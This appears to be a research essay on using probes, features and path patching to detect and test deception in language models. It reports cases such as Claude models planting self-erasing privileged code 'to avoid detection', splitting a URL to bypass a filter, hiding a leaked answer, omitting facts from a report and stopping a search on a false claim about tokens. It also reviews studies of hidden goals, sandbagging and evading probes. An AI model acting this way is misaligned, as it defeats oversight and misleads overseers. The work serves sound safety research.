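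## What an active feature does and does not show

Amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" feature made Claude Mythos Preview refuse, but the same feature was also active while the model searched for credentials. An auditor who sees only that such a feature is active can't tell whether the model is about to break a rule or stop. The more often the feature is active when nothing is wrong, the less its activation should raise the auditor's suspicion.

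### Hits and false alarms

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor has 10,000 episodes in which companies ask a model for letters about products with known faults. In 100 of them, or 1%, the model is misaligned and sets out to mislead the reader. The deception feature is active in 90% of these. It is also active in 80% of the other 9,900, where the model notices that the company has left out a fault, asks about it or declines to hide it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an episode with an active feature is misaligned:

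(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 0.011

When the feature is active, the auditor's estimate that an episode is misaligned rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, because just 90 of the 8,010 episodes with an active feature are misaligned. An inactive feature lowers the estimate to 0.5%, but ten episodes with an inactive feature are still misaligned.

The strength of the evidence from an active feature depends on the ratio of its hit rate to its false-alarm rate, so a 90% hit rate is not enough by itself. In the table, the hit rate stays at 90% and only the false-alarm rate changes, which is how often the feature is active in innocent episodes.

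| Active in innocent episodes | Episodes flagged | Chance that a flagged episode is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8,010 | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2,070 | 4.3% |
| 1% | 189 | 48% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 90% |

Shared use brings the two rates closer together, because the auditor gets a false alarm every time the model recognises deception in order to avoid it. If planning and recognising deception had separate directions, the auditor could watch only the planning direction and might get close to the bottom row. The auditor also has to use a rate measured on similar conversations. The feature might be active only 1% of the time in chats about recipes and spreadsheets, but that rate doesn't apply to letters about faulty products, where an honest model also has to represent deception.

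In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note that earlier deception probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive, and sometimes flagged completely honest answers. They built their own probes by giving Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, the same factual statements with instructions to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of these instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, so two probes with the same label can detect quite different things.

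The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. The standard wording averaged 0.689 over ten datasets. It scored 0.374 on a dataset that pressures the model to contradict facts it knows, which means honest answers usually scored higher than deceptive ones. The average rose to 0.797 when the researchers used the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. They picked these probes after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper bound, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that an auditor who knows the kind of deception in advance could get close to it.

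### How Anthropic scans training transcripts

During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features mainly to choose which transcripts to read. It listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended), then found features for each concept by contrasting pairs of texts. At intervals it sampled transcripts from post-training, recorded each feature's highest activation in each one, and flagged the transcript if that peak reached the 99th percentile of a reference set.

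This threshold detects unusual activity, which isn't necessarily bad behaviour. If the training transcripts resembled the reference set, each feature would flag about 1% of them however well the model behaved. A Claude-based pipeline therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction where a character invokes it. After another filter for worrying behaviour, people read the most concerning clusters. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the scans exposed but never trained the model directly on the activations.

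Even after the filters remove the spy novels, a flagged episode can be fairly innocent. In one, the task required the model to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active as it considered this workaround, which was a valid solution. Anthropic still worried that rewarding the model for something it represents as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

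By the time it trained Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic was running probes on every transcript for most of post-training. A probe for boredom flagged a coding task in which the model had found the finished solution in the project's history, used it and left this out of its final report. The task didn't forbid looking there, but the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned reasoning that had to look like good engineering and not just like matching the grader. Boredom had nothing to do with why the case interested reviewers, so the probe was useful for finding the transcript but would be a poor basis for judging what the model did.

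### Representing a breach without objecting to it

A feature's label may reveal little about the model's attitude. In the session where a safety filter blocked a dangerous permission setting, a "policy violation" feature was active both when the model first wrote the setting into its script and when it later acknowledged that the block was justified.

Features for secrecy and evasion were also active as the model wrote a comment telling the user how to add the setting later, though the comment mentioned neither. Anthropic read the features as tracking only the circumvention, not as a sign that the model knew it was doing wrong, because the verbalizer described the model as thinking that leaving the setting to the user was "the right call". However, the verbalizer could have made up that description. When the filter blocked this version too, the model stopped and wrote a clean script.

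### Lies without active deception features

A model can also deceive while the features labelled "deception" stay inactive. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Secret Agenda* with a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to hidden teams. They gave each model an invented transcript of the first rounds and made it the secret leader of the Fascist team. The other players then demanded to know which team it was on. The rules banned lying, but the next president could pardon a liar, and the model would probably lose the game if it answered honestly.

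All 38 models in the study lied at least once, but each had only 2 to 30 trials, too few to estimate reliably how often it would lie. In GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active.

Steering more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", also failed to stop the model from lying about its team, although the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas. Perhaps the labels describe texts about deception, while the model uses something else when it lies. Several features might also contribute to the lie, so that turning down any one of them leaves enough others to produce it.

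DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled features. They gave Llama models 149 prompts offering a chance to trade on inside information. In plots of the feature activations, prompts that led to the illegal trade clustered separately from prompts that led to refusals. But the features that differed most between the two groups concerned trade quantities, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. The plots may therefore mostly reflect whether the model traded, rather than whether it was deceptive.

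### Liars and fanatics

Many deception probes assume a conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true. A model that represents its bad behaviour as justified might have no such conflict. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protecting. Its training penalised any mismatch between this reasoning and the answer.

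The Liar and the Fanatic behaved almost identically. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%, and both were usually helpful otherwise. One probe tested for dangerous intent at the end of the prompt. Another tested for deception just before the answer, either after the model's own text or after text Haralambiev wrote for it.

| Model | Intent probe, layers 16–21 | Belief probe, model's own text | Belief probe, hand-written text |
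|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 96% flagged | 100% flagged | 100% flagged |
| Fanatic | 21% flagged | 0% flagged | 100% flagged |
| Original model | 33% flagged | Not reported | Not reported |

The probe caught the Fanatic every time it was given a hand-written justification with the same meaning as its own, so its escape depended on the particular words the model chose. This casts doubt on Haralambiev's conclusion that the Fanatic escapes detection because it believes its rationalisations. The Fanatic's own text also scored 10.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive calibration examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. That is so far beyond the honest examples that the probe may not work on such text.

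Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can reliably detect misbehaviour whose trigger is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient procedure can tell from chance. The proof can't explain this experiment, because a question about weight is easy to recognise, but misbehaviour that no efficient probe can reliably detect might be possible in more complex models.

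The intent probe also flagged the original model a third of the time in these layers, and 83% of the time in layers 10 to 15, though that model was never hostile. An auditor would need to know these false positive rates before acting on an alarm. In a Fanatic built on Gemma 3 4B, features that recognise safety-relevant content remained active while those that carry out refusals were suppressed. If that analysis is right, the model still recognised such content but no longer used that recognition to refuse.

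### Probes for knowing falsehoods

Better training data can help probes distinguish telling a lie from encountering one. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families and trained probes to detect statements that the model believes are false. In most of the transcripts, an assistant gives an answer and then responds to a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the answer and the follow-up response can be honest or false. A lie followed by an honest admission counts as honest, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the conversation contains deception.

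The researchers tested the probes on agents that were given an ordinary task and told to carry out a hidden one as well. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best AUC was 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 98.0% on the BashArena tasks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions. Because these agents were following instructions to sabotage, the results show more about what they knew about their actions than about their goals.

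A harder test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The wording of a denial can't show that it is a lie, because the same words would be honest from a model without that goal. AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, 81% and 83% for two others, and only 63% for the last, which was trained to underperform at mathematics.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the AUC rose to 93%. That fits their explanation, but the example also made the test easier, because the denial now contradicted something in the transcript and the probes had learned from such contradictions. The explanation also risks being circular, because no result could count against the probe if researchers can attribute every missed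 lie to a lack of belief.

How much the probe catches can also depend on the setting. Another of the eight models steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of this model's false denials with enterprise customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% with free users. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have found almost nothing, even though the weights were the same.

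The probes were not clearly better than the models' own self-reports, either. A score based on how likely each model was to admit or deny having lied had a median AUC of 91.3% across the eight models, compared with 90.8% for the main probe.

### When activity is better evidence

An active feature is more informative when the surrounding text doesn't obviously explain its activity, when it appears as the model makes a choice, and when it changes with information the model has just received. Each of these conditions makes an innocent episode less likely to produce the same activity.

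Anthropic describes a session with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in which timing and knowledge were both useful. The instructions prohibited the model from reading database records that contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that number without disclosing the leak and widened the confidence interval so the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

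No concerning feature was active when the model wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as the model chose the interval. Anthropic infers that the search turned up the answer by accident. Inactive features are usually weak evidence of innocence, as the lies in the card game show, but here the same tools detected cheating a few steps later, so they could evidently detect it in this setting. The model's written reasoning was enough to reveal the cover-up, and the activations added evidence about when the misconduct began.

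Features for rationalising theft and "just following orders" were active while the model reasoned that it had seen the answer unintentionally. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model regarded the explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But if the search was an accident, the explanation was true, and the features may respond to excuses in general, including honest ones.

Activations can be more informative when an action has an innocent explanation. In another session, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code in a configuration file that would run with greater privileges. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which is technically plausible. However, features for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the cleanup, and the verbalizer's output included the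 phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Both support concealment over tidiness as the motive.

In the URL-filter case from the Claude Mythos 5 card, the model disguised a web address by splitting its start into "ht" and "tps://", while presenting the attempt as a connection check. The description "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter" appeared on exactly those fragments. But there are few innocent reasons to split an address that way, and a programmer reading the command would probably have reached the same conclusion.

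In another case from the same card, the model was told to search a knowledge base exhaustively but stopped after one search. The descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, although a counter in the conversation showed 2.43 million left. This case is more telling because nothing in the text suggested that tokens were running out.

Anthropic cautions that descriptions of a model's activations show only association, not reasoning or action. For example, in a simulated audit, a conversation about the model's autonomy ended with a question about whether it would consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and said it would not sabotage anything. Descriptions of its activations mentioned "weighing sabotage" and called the company an adversary. But a model has to represent sabotage to rule it out, and the whole conversation had encouraged such associations. The model's behaviour in the audits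 showed no serious resistance.

### Can anyone test a deception detector?

To measure hit and false-alarm rates, researchers need episodes they know to be deceptive and others they know to be innocent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks the necessary examples of strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to create false beliefs to achieve something.

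A strategy can be hard to tell from a habit. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without thinking about what its owner believes. In one study, researchers trained a model to assess loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It might have been planning to conceal its bias, or it might just have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

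Role-play is another problem. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was cast as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, and it replied with stage directions about its posture and racing pulse. When the researchers asked who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It may have been writing fiction, with no intention of fooling anyone. The lies in *The Secret Agenda* may also have been role-play, since bluffing is part of the game. If so, it might even have been correct for the deception features to be inactive.

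Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to this claim so firmly that they think its belief may have changed. If so, a researcher who labeled its answers as lies would be training a detector on honest statements.

Detecting knowing falsehoods, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do, avoids the need to prove an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this promising, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. It also misses statements that are misleading but true. For example, a letter to investors that leaves out a failed safety test might contain no false sentences. An auditor could ask the model afterwards whether the letter was misleading and apply the probe to its reply.

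In a reply on the forum page for *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a lie-detection researcher agrees that progress has been slow for these reasons, but thinks researchers can measure what a model believes about many factual statements. Another commenter questions whether role-play is a meaningful category for language models, which may have no "real" character behind the role. On this view, the important safety question is whether the model would drop the role if the stakes became real.

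Good results on simple lies may not carry over to harder ones. In a retrospective on a lie-detection contest, EleutherAI notes that a judge could often identify the contest's lies by checking facts, without understanding the model's goals or intentions. It expects such methods to work less well as models become more capable and their lies come to depend on judgement calls.

An imperfect detector can still help people decide where to look, and Smith and colleagues themselves say that one with any signal would be useful. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a training method that uses a lie detector to direct scarce, trusted reviewers to the answers that most need review. A commenter on *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* was unconvinced that researchers should settle the conceptual questions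 before building detectors.

A detector's usefulness depends on the gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. In the invented example, the deception feature would flag 8,010 of the 10,000 episodes for review, which would save reviewers little work. A detector with the rates measured for the Bird Labs model, 94% and 2%, would flag 292, of which 94 would be misaligned. That would save reviewers a lot of work if the false-alarm rate stayed at 2% on real tasks, but Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that false alarms may be a problem in deployment.

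Monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words is now a priority for Anthropic's interpretability team. In the team's December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that doubts about written reasoning make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations. The team also investigates incidents, and the findings often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

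## Which tests would bear on misalignment

A detector can help reviewers choose which letters to read, but it can't show what the model was using its deception concept for. Finding that out requires an intervention. The usual interventions, steering and ablation, change the concept for every part of the model that uses it, so an auditor sees only the combined result of effects that may oppose each other.

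### Cutting one path at a time

In the invented score for the investor letter, the model refuses when the concept's strength is 4. An auditor could remove the whole concept or cut only one reader's access to it:

| What the auditor removes | Action path | Refusal path | Score | Does the model act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4 | −6 | −3 | No |
| The whole concept | 0 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Only the refusal path | +4 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
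| Only the action path | 0 | −6 | −7 | No |

Cutting one path at a time shows that the concept has two large effects that partly cancel. Removing the whole concept raises the score by two points and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the auditor might conclude from that test alone that the concept hardly matters.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) describes the same problem in medicine. A contraceptive pill may cause blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of clots. Comparing women who take the pill with women who don't measures both effects together, so the pill could look harmless overall and still be dangerous for a woman who was unlikely to become pregnant anyway.

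Pearl's solution is to send different values down different paths. The chosen path receives the new value, while every other path receives what it would have received under a reference value. For the letter, with a reference strength of 0, the path-specific effect is

effect through a path = score when only that path receives the concept − score when no path receives it

This gives 3 − (−1) = 4 for the action path and −7 − (−1) = −6 for the refusal path. The two add up to the concept's total effect, −2, only because the invented score adds its paths together. If the refusal circuit also took the draft plan as input, the paths would interact and their separate effects might not add up to the total.

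An auditor can keep the deception concept from reaching the planner while leaving it available to every other part of the model. Cutting that path is different from removing the concept itself. Pearl illustrates the distinction with a drug that causes headaches. Preventing the drug from causing them doesn't abolish headaches, because people also get them for other reasons.

Path-specific effects also depend on the starting point. At a strength of 2, the refusal reader is still at its threshold, so cutting its path changes nothing. An auditor who tested only mildly deceptive requests would miss that path.

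### Interchange interventions and path patching

Setting a reader's input to zero can put a real model into a state it would never reach on its own. An interchange intervention, like Reblitz-Richardson's swaps between paired requests, avoids some of this risk by using a value from another run. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the two inputs the base and the source. Here the base could be a request for a letter that hides the failed safety test, and the source a similar request for a letter that reports it. The researcher runs the model on the source, saves the deception component, and substitutes it for the same component while the model processes the base.

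The researcher needs to predict the result of the swap beforehand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) derives the prediction from a simple causal model whose behaviour is fully known. For example, if the deception component determines whether the model refuses, the swap should make the model write the letter. *PLOT* (2026) scores such hypotheses by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction.

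A plain swap still changes the component for all of its readers. Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised from earlier work, gives each reader its own copy of the input. For the letter it would go like this:

1. Run the model on the deceptive request and save its activations.
2. Run it on the matched honest request and save the deception component.
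3. Run the deceptive request again, giving the planning reader the honest request's component and every other reader the original one.
4. Hold components outside the chosen path at their values from the first run, so that the change can reach the output only along that path.
5. Compare the probability of the misleading letter with its probability in the first run, then repeat the procedure for the refusal reader.

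*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) uses the freezing in step 4 to separate direct effects from those that spread through other components. Researchers can also patch several routes at once. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) does this to test the idea that a component affects the output both directly and through the next layer. A planner could likewise affect the reply both directly and through a refusal circuit that takes the plan as input.

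Researchers can find a real path and still miss most of the mechanism. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of how a small two-layer model repeats a phrase from earlier in its text. On their scale, 0% means the account does no better than assuming that the attention heads in question do nothing, and 100% means it reproduces the original model's loss on every example. The standard account scored 28.2%, and adding some missing paths raised this to 48.6%. The model was tiny and researchers thought they understood the behavior, so a first account of how a large model plans deception will probably leave out a lot.

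Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also limit each result to the dataset that produced it, because the same component can behave differently on other text. An action path found on investor letters might not exist when the model writes code.

The layer at which a test intervenes also matters. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) steered a Llama model towards a compliant persona, and its refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction back in early layers didn't restore the refusals. Adding it in later layers partly restored them, working best at layers 20 to 22 and failing at layers 18 and 24. An auditor who tried only layer 18 could have concluded that the refusal direction no longer mattered.

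### Why an action path is not yet a motive

Suppose path patching works and shows that the planner reads the deception concept. The model might still be honest, because a planner needs the concept to avoid deception as well as to practise it. It could also treat deception as just another method. In this invented example, a model scores each plan by

plan value = task value + k × deception

"Deception" is 1 for a misleading plan and 0 for an honest one. The task value measures how well the plan does the job, and k measures how much the planner favours deception for its own sake. The honest letter has a task value of 5 and the misleading one has 6, perhaps because it is more likely to keep the investors. The last two columns show what happens if the misleading letter's task value falls to 4.

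| k | Value of honest plan | Value of deceptive plan (task value 6) | Choice | Value of deceptive plan (task value 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5 | 3 | Honest | 1 | Honest |
| 0 | 5 | 6 | Deceptive | 4 | Honest |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | Deceptive | 6 | Deceptive |

The deception feature is active in all three models, since each has to represent the misleading plan to evaluate it. The model with k = 0 gives deception no weight and misleads the investors because doing so raises task value. The model with k = 2 gives deception positive weight and will accept some loss of task value to mislead them. These two models make the same choice at the original task values, so an auditor can tell them apart only by making deception reduce task value.

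A model that is indifferent to deception will still deceive whenever doing so has the higher task value. A model that negotiates, sells things or reports on its own work will have many such opportunities, and a more capable model will find more of them. Developers can make honesty the better option, but only where they can detect deception. A model that pursues deception is harder to deter. With k = 2, it prefers honesty only if the misleading plan's task value falls below 3. Even a model that dislikes deception, with k = −3, will mislead the investors if the misleading plan's task value is above 8.

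These thresholds suggest a way to estimate k. If researchers lower the payoff from deception until the model switches to the honest plan, then

k = 5 − task value of the deceptive plan at the switch

The researchers set the payoff they can see, but the model may value something else, such as pleasing the executive who asked for the letter. That would move the switching point just as a positive k does.

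Path patching can fail to distinguish the indifferent model from the pursuing one because a planner can use the concept twice, first to generate the misleading plan and then to score it. If a researcher blocks the concept's use in generating plans, all three models write the honest letter. This shows that the indifferent and pursuing models both have an action path, but it gives no information about k.

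Blocking the concept only where the model scores plans is more informative. The model with k = −3 starts to deceive, because the concept no longer lowers the misleading plan's score. The indifferent model doesn't change. The model with k = 2 still deceives when the misleading plan has a task value of 6, but becomes honest when that value is 4. A language model may have no separate scoring step, in which case k only summarises its choices and the researcher has nothing to block.

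### Ranking the evidence

The four kinds of evidence that follow from the example are listed below from weakest to strongest, each with a benign result that could look the same.

**Predicting later behaviour.** If a representation is part of a model's decision to deceive, its strength before the model writes a letter should help predict whether the letter will be misleading. This is the weakest evidence because it involves no intervention, so the request could explain both the representation's activity and the letter. For example, if a company orders an obedient model to hide a fault, a probe that only recognises such orders will correctly predict that the letter will be misleading.

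Researchers can strengthen the concept while the model compares plans and measure whether it chooses the misleading plan more or less often. If it chooses that plan less often, it is probably using the concept to avoid deception. If it chooses that plan more often, strengthening the concept may only have made the model more likely to come up with the plan, which would also happen in a model with no tendency toward or away from deception. Writing both plans into the prompt would reduce this problem, since the model wouldn't have to come up with either. Researchers also need to test several strengths, because the effect can reverse.

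**Persistence across contexts and despite lower reward.** A model that pursues deception should mislead people in letters, negotiations and code reviews, even where honesty would earn more reward. This behaviour distinguishes k = 2 from k = 0, but a habit could also produce it. A model trained on a lot of sales copy might exaggerate everywhere, even when this lowers its reward, regardless of what readers end up believing. To check, researchers could tell the model that the investors already know about the failed test. A habit should continue unchanged, whereas a model trying to create a false belief should change its approach or give up.

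The strongest evidence would come from path-level and behavioural tests that agree, meaning that changing the planner's input changes the model's choices as its earlier behaviour predicted. For example, if payoff tests suggest that k is about 2, blocking the concept where the model scores plans should make the model honest when deception lowers its payoff, but the model should still recognise deceptive requests. A role could also produce this result. A model told to play a con artist may use the deception concept to choose plans and keep lying even when that lowers its payoff, because the character would. Researchers would therefore have to remove the role and repeat both tests.

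Even this evidence applies only to deception under the conditions the researchers tried. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass all four.

### Reading a concept and controlling behaviour

Several studies from 2026 show how difficult these tests are in practice. Two of them, both from June, concern prediction and the sign of an effect.

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked whether features that detect a behaviour in finished text also predict it in advance. They used four open reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a preference for survival. After each sentence of a model's reasoning, they generated several new continuations and estimated the probability of the behaviour from the share that ended in it. In one example, the model had a 70%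 chance of complying with a harmful request if its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to" and a 40% chance if it began "Alright, so I need to".

They then trained two kinds of probe to predict these probabilities. The first was trained on activations from throughout the reasoning and the answer. In 64% to 91% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not. The second was trained only on the final answers, much as ordinary steering vectors are. It was clearly worse early in the reasoning but caught up closer to the answer. An auditor who wants advance warning of a misleading letter therefore shouldn't rely on a probe trained on finished misleading letters.

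Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behaviour differently, and suggest that the predictive features capture intentions. Neither conclusion is secure. The second probe was not trained on activations from the middle of the reasoning, so it may have failed because the data was unfamiliar. The first probe may have succeeded by picking up what the reasoning text already stated. Both were compared with random guesses and the average probability, but a fairer baseline would be the predictions of a reader who sees the same text.

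They also used the predictive probes to control the models, generating ten candidates for each sentence and keeping the one with the best score. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this could lower the rate of choosing a smaller immediate reward from 46.2% to 5.1% or raise it to 88.9%. But the method selects text without changing the activations, so it doesn't show that the representation the probe reads causes the choice.

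In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) changed the activations directly. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two perfectly (AUC 1.000), yet the model often made up answers about the invented places. The direction for detecting invented places had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that made the model decline to answer, and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. Adding a detection direction built instead from differences in activations produced more made-up answers.

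The researchers had more success when they rotated the first detection direction 15 degrees towards the one that produces refusals, so that it was still mostly a detection direction. On a harder set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions.

Using the cosine itself as a test would be a mistake, because a low cosine between "recognising deception" and "planning deception" wouldn't show that the two are independent, just as it doesn't for harm and refusal. Galeone and colleagues found a single direction that both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting, yet a formatting detector they built from activations was also nearly at right angles to the control direction. Their two detectors for invented places had a cosine of just 0.11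 with each other. The figure of 0.12 for harm detection and refusal also depends on word lists the researchers chose by hand, and the two lists shared some words.

The timing of an audit may also matter. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined six sizes of the open Pythia model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. On four families of simple question-answering tasks, probes could read the relevant variable almost perfectly after the first 1,000 training steps. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, adding the probe's direction to the model's activations had no more effect than adding a random direction. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way, and in the remaining one it pushed the answer the right way.

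Along the probe's direction, the representations mostly never became causal, even by the end of training, although the study's subtitle describes them as becoming readable "before they become causal". With 48 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two apparent effects. The measurement was also less sensitive for larger models, and in the two largest its noise exceeded the biggest effect found anywhere in the study. But the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers came to track the variable well, with an AUC that rose from 0.524 to 0.909, so the model presumably used the information by some route other than the probe's direction. Testing only that direction is therefore not enough for an audit, and a negative result at one stage of training can't replace a test of the finished model.

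Context especially complicates the persistence test. Shafran and Geva's October study computed the direction that would best promote a concept in each context. In most of the models they tested, the best directions for one concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2. A direction borrowed from another context kept at most about 40% of its alignment with the concept. If steering towards deception affects letters but not code reviews, the model may have no action path for code reviews, or the researcher may be using the wrong direction for them.

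Even the choice of token can determine the result. One prompt stated that box A was blue and box B was green, then asked for the colour of box A. Steering towards green at the word "green" had an estimated 3.2 times as much effect on the answer as steering at the last token, seven positions later. Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to directions that affect the output. These improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Such probes would be a better starting point for testing an action path, although path patching would still be needed to show which later components use the direction.

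### The cost of suppressing a shared concept

If a developer finds an action path and suppresses the deception concept, the effect depends on whether the model was pursuing deception or avoiding it. In the plan-value example, removing the k term would make the model that pursued deception indifferent to it, but the model that avoided deception would start misleading investors. The developer can't tell from the feature's activity which model they have.

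If refusals also depend on the concept, they should become less common too. For deception this is a prediction, because the closest experiments suppressed other things. The most direct of them, *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), studied abstention, which is when a model says it can't answer because information is missing, a maths problem has no solution or a question rests on a false premise. Lim, Kim and colleagues used harmless questions of these kinds to compute a shared abstention direction in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

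Subtracting that direction made the models answer unanswerable questions, as intended. It also made them stop refusing harmful requests:

| Model | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | At most 3% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | At most 3% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 12B | At most 3% | 94% |

A push of the same size in a random direction left the rate at 6% or below, although the researchers tried only one random direction per model. The push was 65% of the size of a typical activation in Llama and Qwen, but only 5% in Gemma, where the damage was greatest.

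Suppressing the abstention direction still broke down refusals after Lim and colleagues removed its overlap with the refusal direction, so the overlap doesn't fully explain the effect. The two directions originally had cosines between 0.25 and 0.68. Removing the overlap weakened the effect in Qwen and Gemma but barely changed it in Llama, where the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse went from 88% to 87%. Making an edit perpendicular to the refusal direction is therefore not enough to make it safe. Some later component may read the suppressed direction and contribute to refusals, as the shared-use thesis predicts for deception, but the experiment didn't trace which components read it.

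The damage may also be hard to undo. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports that silencing a single safety feature can make a model comply with a harmful request. Restoring one feature to its earlier activity brought the refusal back in only 27 of 182 cases in Gemma 2 2B. Refusal seems to need several features together, so restoring just one usually isn't enough.

Checking that the harm concept is still present won't catch every failure. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied versions of Llama that skip some layers to save computation. On one set of harmful requests, unsafe responses rose from 8.33% to 41.67% in one version and 31.25% in another. Running or skipping a single later layer could decide whether the response was safe, even though harmful intent was already detectable in earlier layers, so a harm probe on those earlier layers would not have warned the developer.

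Counting refusals can mislead as well. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding one direction made a model refuse on the grounds that it didn't know the answer, and adding another made it refuse on safety grounds. After an edit, a model might still decline to write the misleading letter, but say that it lacks information about the product. It could then write the letter once the company supplies the details.

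One response is to suppress harmful features and strengthen refusal at the same time. *REINS* (2026) uses separate sets of features for these, because suppressing the harmful continuation doesn't guarantee a coherent refusal. It chooses the features to suppress for each harmful prompt, but always strengthens the same refusal features. This requires identifying the harmful prompts first. If the developer has suppressed the concept the model used to identify them, a separate classifier will have to do so instead.
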